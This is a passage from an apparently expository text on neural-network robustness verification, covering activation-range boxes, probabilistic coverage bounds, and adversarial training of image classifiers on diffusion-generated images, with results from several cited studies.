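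Abu Zaid and colleagues proved robustness over less than 1% of the high-density region they intended to cover. They trained a flow on images of zeros and used a small classifier with 91% accuracy. The verifier, Marabou, behaved erratically when several networks were combined, so they had to replace the high-density region with a small box. In 3.7 seconds, Marabou proved that perturbations of size up to 0.001 could not change the label of any image in the box. Checking about 170 images individually would take as long.

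### Using the range of activations

An engineer can also limit a verifier's search without a generative model, by running recorded images through the network's first layers and noting the smallest and largest value at each neuron in a chosen layer. These ranges define a box, and the verifier checks the remaining layers for every combination of values in the box. For a steering network, it might prove that no combination produces a steering angle above 30 degrees.

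We can calculate how often a new image will fall outside the box. Suppose that n recorded images and one new image are independent draws from the operational profile, and that the network was trained on other data. By symmetry, the new image has the largest value at a given neuron with probability at most 1/(n + 1), and the same holds for the smallest value. For m neurons, the probability that at least one value falls outside its recorded range is therefore at most

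2m / (n + 1).

With 100 neurons and 10,000 images, this averages about 2% over possible samples, however many pixels the images have. If the engineer uses the training images instead, the symmetry argument fails, because training has adjusted the neurons to those images.

The box does not capture relationships between neurons. If two neurons always have equal values, the recorded pairs lie on a diagonal line, but the box contains the whole square around it. The verifier may then find a violation that no image can cause. The engineer can exclude many such combinations of values by also recording the range of the difference between pairs of neurons, although each added range may also exclude new images.

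While the network is in use, a program can check whether the current activations lie inside the box. If they do, the proof applies to the output, even if an attacker has altered the image. However, the box contains no information about what the image shows. The engineer can prove that the steering angle never exceeds 30 degrees, but not that the car brakes for every cyclist, unless another method identifies the activations that cyclists produce.

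### How much of the profile a proof covers

A proof over a region can support a claim about real inputs if we know how often they fall inside it. Let U be the region, and suppose that a verifier has proved a property for every input in U. Violations can then occur only outside U, so under the true distribution P,

probability of a violation ≤ 1 − P(U).

If the engineer fixes U in advance and then finds that 10,000 fresh inputs all lie inside it, the rule of 3 gives 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is below 3 in 10,000. This holds even if the density model used to choose U is badly wrong. The fresh inputs do not need labels, and the engineer can use the same inputs again after retraining the network, because P(U) does not depend on the network. (With an activation box, retraining changes the region, so the engineer has to measure its coverage again with new inputs.)

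In a related step, Abu Zaid and colleagues adjust the size of the high-density region until it contains the desired share of held-out images. But the inequality is useful only if a verifier can handle a region that contains nearly all real inputs. A box that covers less than 1% of the high-density region leaves the upper limit close to 100%. For a generator with two latent numbers, P(U) may be zero. In these experiments, the difficulty of verification limited the claim more than errors in the density model did.

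The bound also cannot replace evidence about rare inputs. By the same rule, claiming fewer than one violation per million inputs would still require about three million independent inputs, all inside U.

### Training on generated images

Adversarial training often overfits, so robustness on test images declines while the training loss keeps falling. More training images can help. Sehwag and colleagues generated extra images with models trained only on the original training set, and used equal numbers of real and generated images in each training step. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, images from the diffusion model DDPM raised robust accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6% and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.9% to 87.0%.

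Training on generated images can even produce a more robust network than training on real ones. In the comparison of seven generators, a smaller network trained only on DDPM images reached a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 48.7% for the same network type trained on the 50,000 real images. But the choice of generator mattered. Adding StyleGAN images lowered the larger network's robust accuracy from 53.1% to 52.5%. On ImageNet, DDPM images added only 0.3 percentage points.

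Later researchers used many more images and better diffusion models. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare several of these results with their own. They also add a second use of the diffusion model, training the classifier to produce internal features similar to the diffusion model's. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks:

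| Generated images | Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 67.3% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 71.3% |
| 50 million, with matched features | ViT-B/2 | 72.0% |

The table does not isolate the effect of more images, because the larger sets were used with longer training and, in the last two rows, a different type of network. The gains now extend to ImageNet, where four million generated images raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3% under perturbations of up to 4/255, and matching the features raised it to 56.4%.

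The CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000 real images, so Hoeffding's margin for each figure is about 1.4 percentage points. The increase from 53.1% to 60.6% is far too large to be due to the choice of test images. The difference between 71.3% and 72.0% is less certain, although testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise than the two separate margins suggest. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples, so each network's true robust accuracy may be lower than its measured figure.

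### Why a flawed generator can still help

*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) gives a theoretical bound that improves as generated images enlarge the training set but worsens with the total variation distance between generated and real images. This bound cannot explain the success of DDPM. Even a small network can tell DDPM images from real ones almost without error, so the total variation distance between them is close to 1. Halving this penalty, since half the training images are real, still leaves it far larger than a gain of 7.5 percentage points.

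Sehwag and colleagues measured a low ARC for DDPM, which suggests that much of that distance may come from faint artefacts that small perturbations erase. Such artefacts would do little harm to adversarial training, which trains a network to keep its output the same under changes of that size.

The extra images also make it harder for a network to memorise its training set, even if they have the wrong frequencies or aren't especially realistic. Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason the method works. They cite evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, and find that training on them concentrates the information a classifier uses in fewer directions.

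*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports a similar difference. The researchers selected about 50 good examples from each generation method and gave them to classifiers trained on real images. The classifiers recognised a larger share of these than of matching real images. The researchers conclude that the generators mostly produced simple, typical members of each class rather than difficult cases near a boundary.

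Simple generated images may still be useful for training, even though a failure rate measured on them will be lower than the rate on real images. For example, training on them might reduce a network's failure rate on real images from 8% to 5%, while its failure rate on generated images is only 2%.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove how large the difference between the two failure rates can be. Suppose some real images lie in a region where the generator never produces anything. A sufficiently flexible classifier can give the best possible label to every generated image and the wrong label to every real image in that region. No amount of generated test data can reveal these errors, because none of it falls in the region where they occur. This can happen even when the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions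 is arbitrarily small, since the real images may lie very close to generated ones.

A low error rate on generated images does not guarantee a low error rate on real ones. One demonstration used 32,200 images from four generators, with each image made as a counterpart to a real ImageNet photograph. A deliberately constructed classifier had an error rate of at most 0.5% on the generated images and up to 99.25% on the real ones.

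Such a classifier must change its answer abruptly between a generated image and a nearby real one. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how fast the classifier's output, and the true odds of each label, can change. Suppose a two-class network's output is positive for one class and negative for the other, and changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the output at a generated image is a positive value m, the predicted label stays the same for every input closer than m/L. The guarantee therefore depends on how many real images lie close enough to generated training images, and the engineer has to measure this with real images.

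Ordinary training does not normally produce a classifier like the one in this counterexample. Odunlami and colleagues found that, across many standard types of network, networks with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on real ones. An engineer might reasonably use generated images to choose which networks to test further, but this correlation does not make the error rate on generated images an upper limit on the error rate in use. Odunlami and colleagues recommend rigorous validation on real data.

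Sehwag and colleagues kept to this distinction in their certified results. They trained a network with ten million generated images and then used randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image and guarantees, with high confidence, that small perturbations cannot change the result. The certified accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 63.8% for an earlier network trained with 500,000 extra real images. Each guarantee applies to the area around one real test image, and the 66.2% is an average over such images, so both hold whether or not the generator's distribution was correct.
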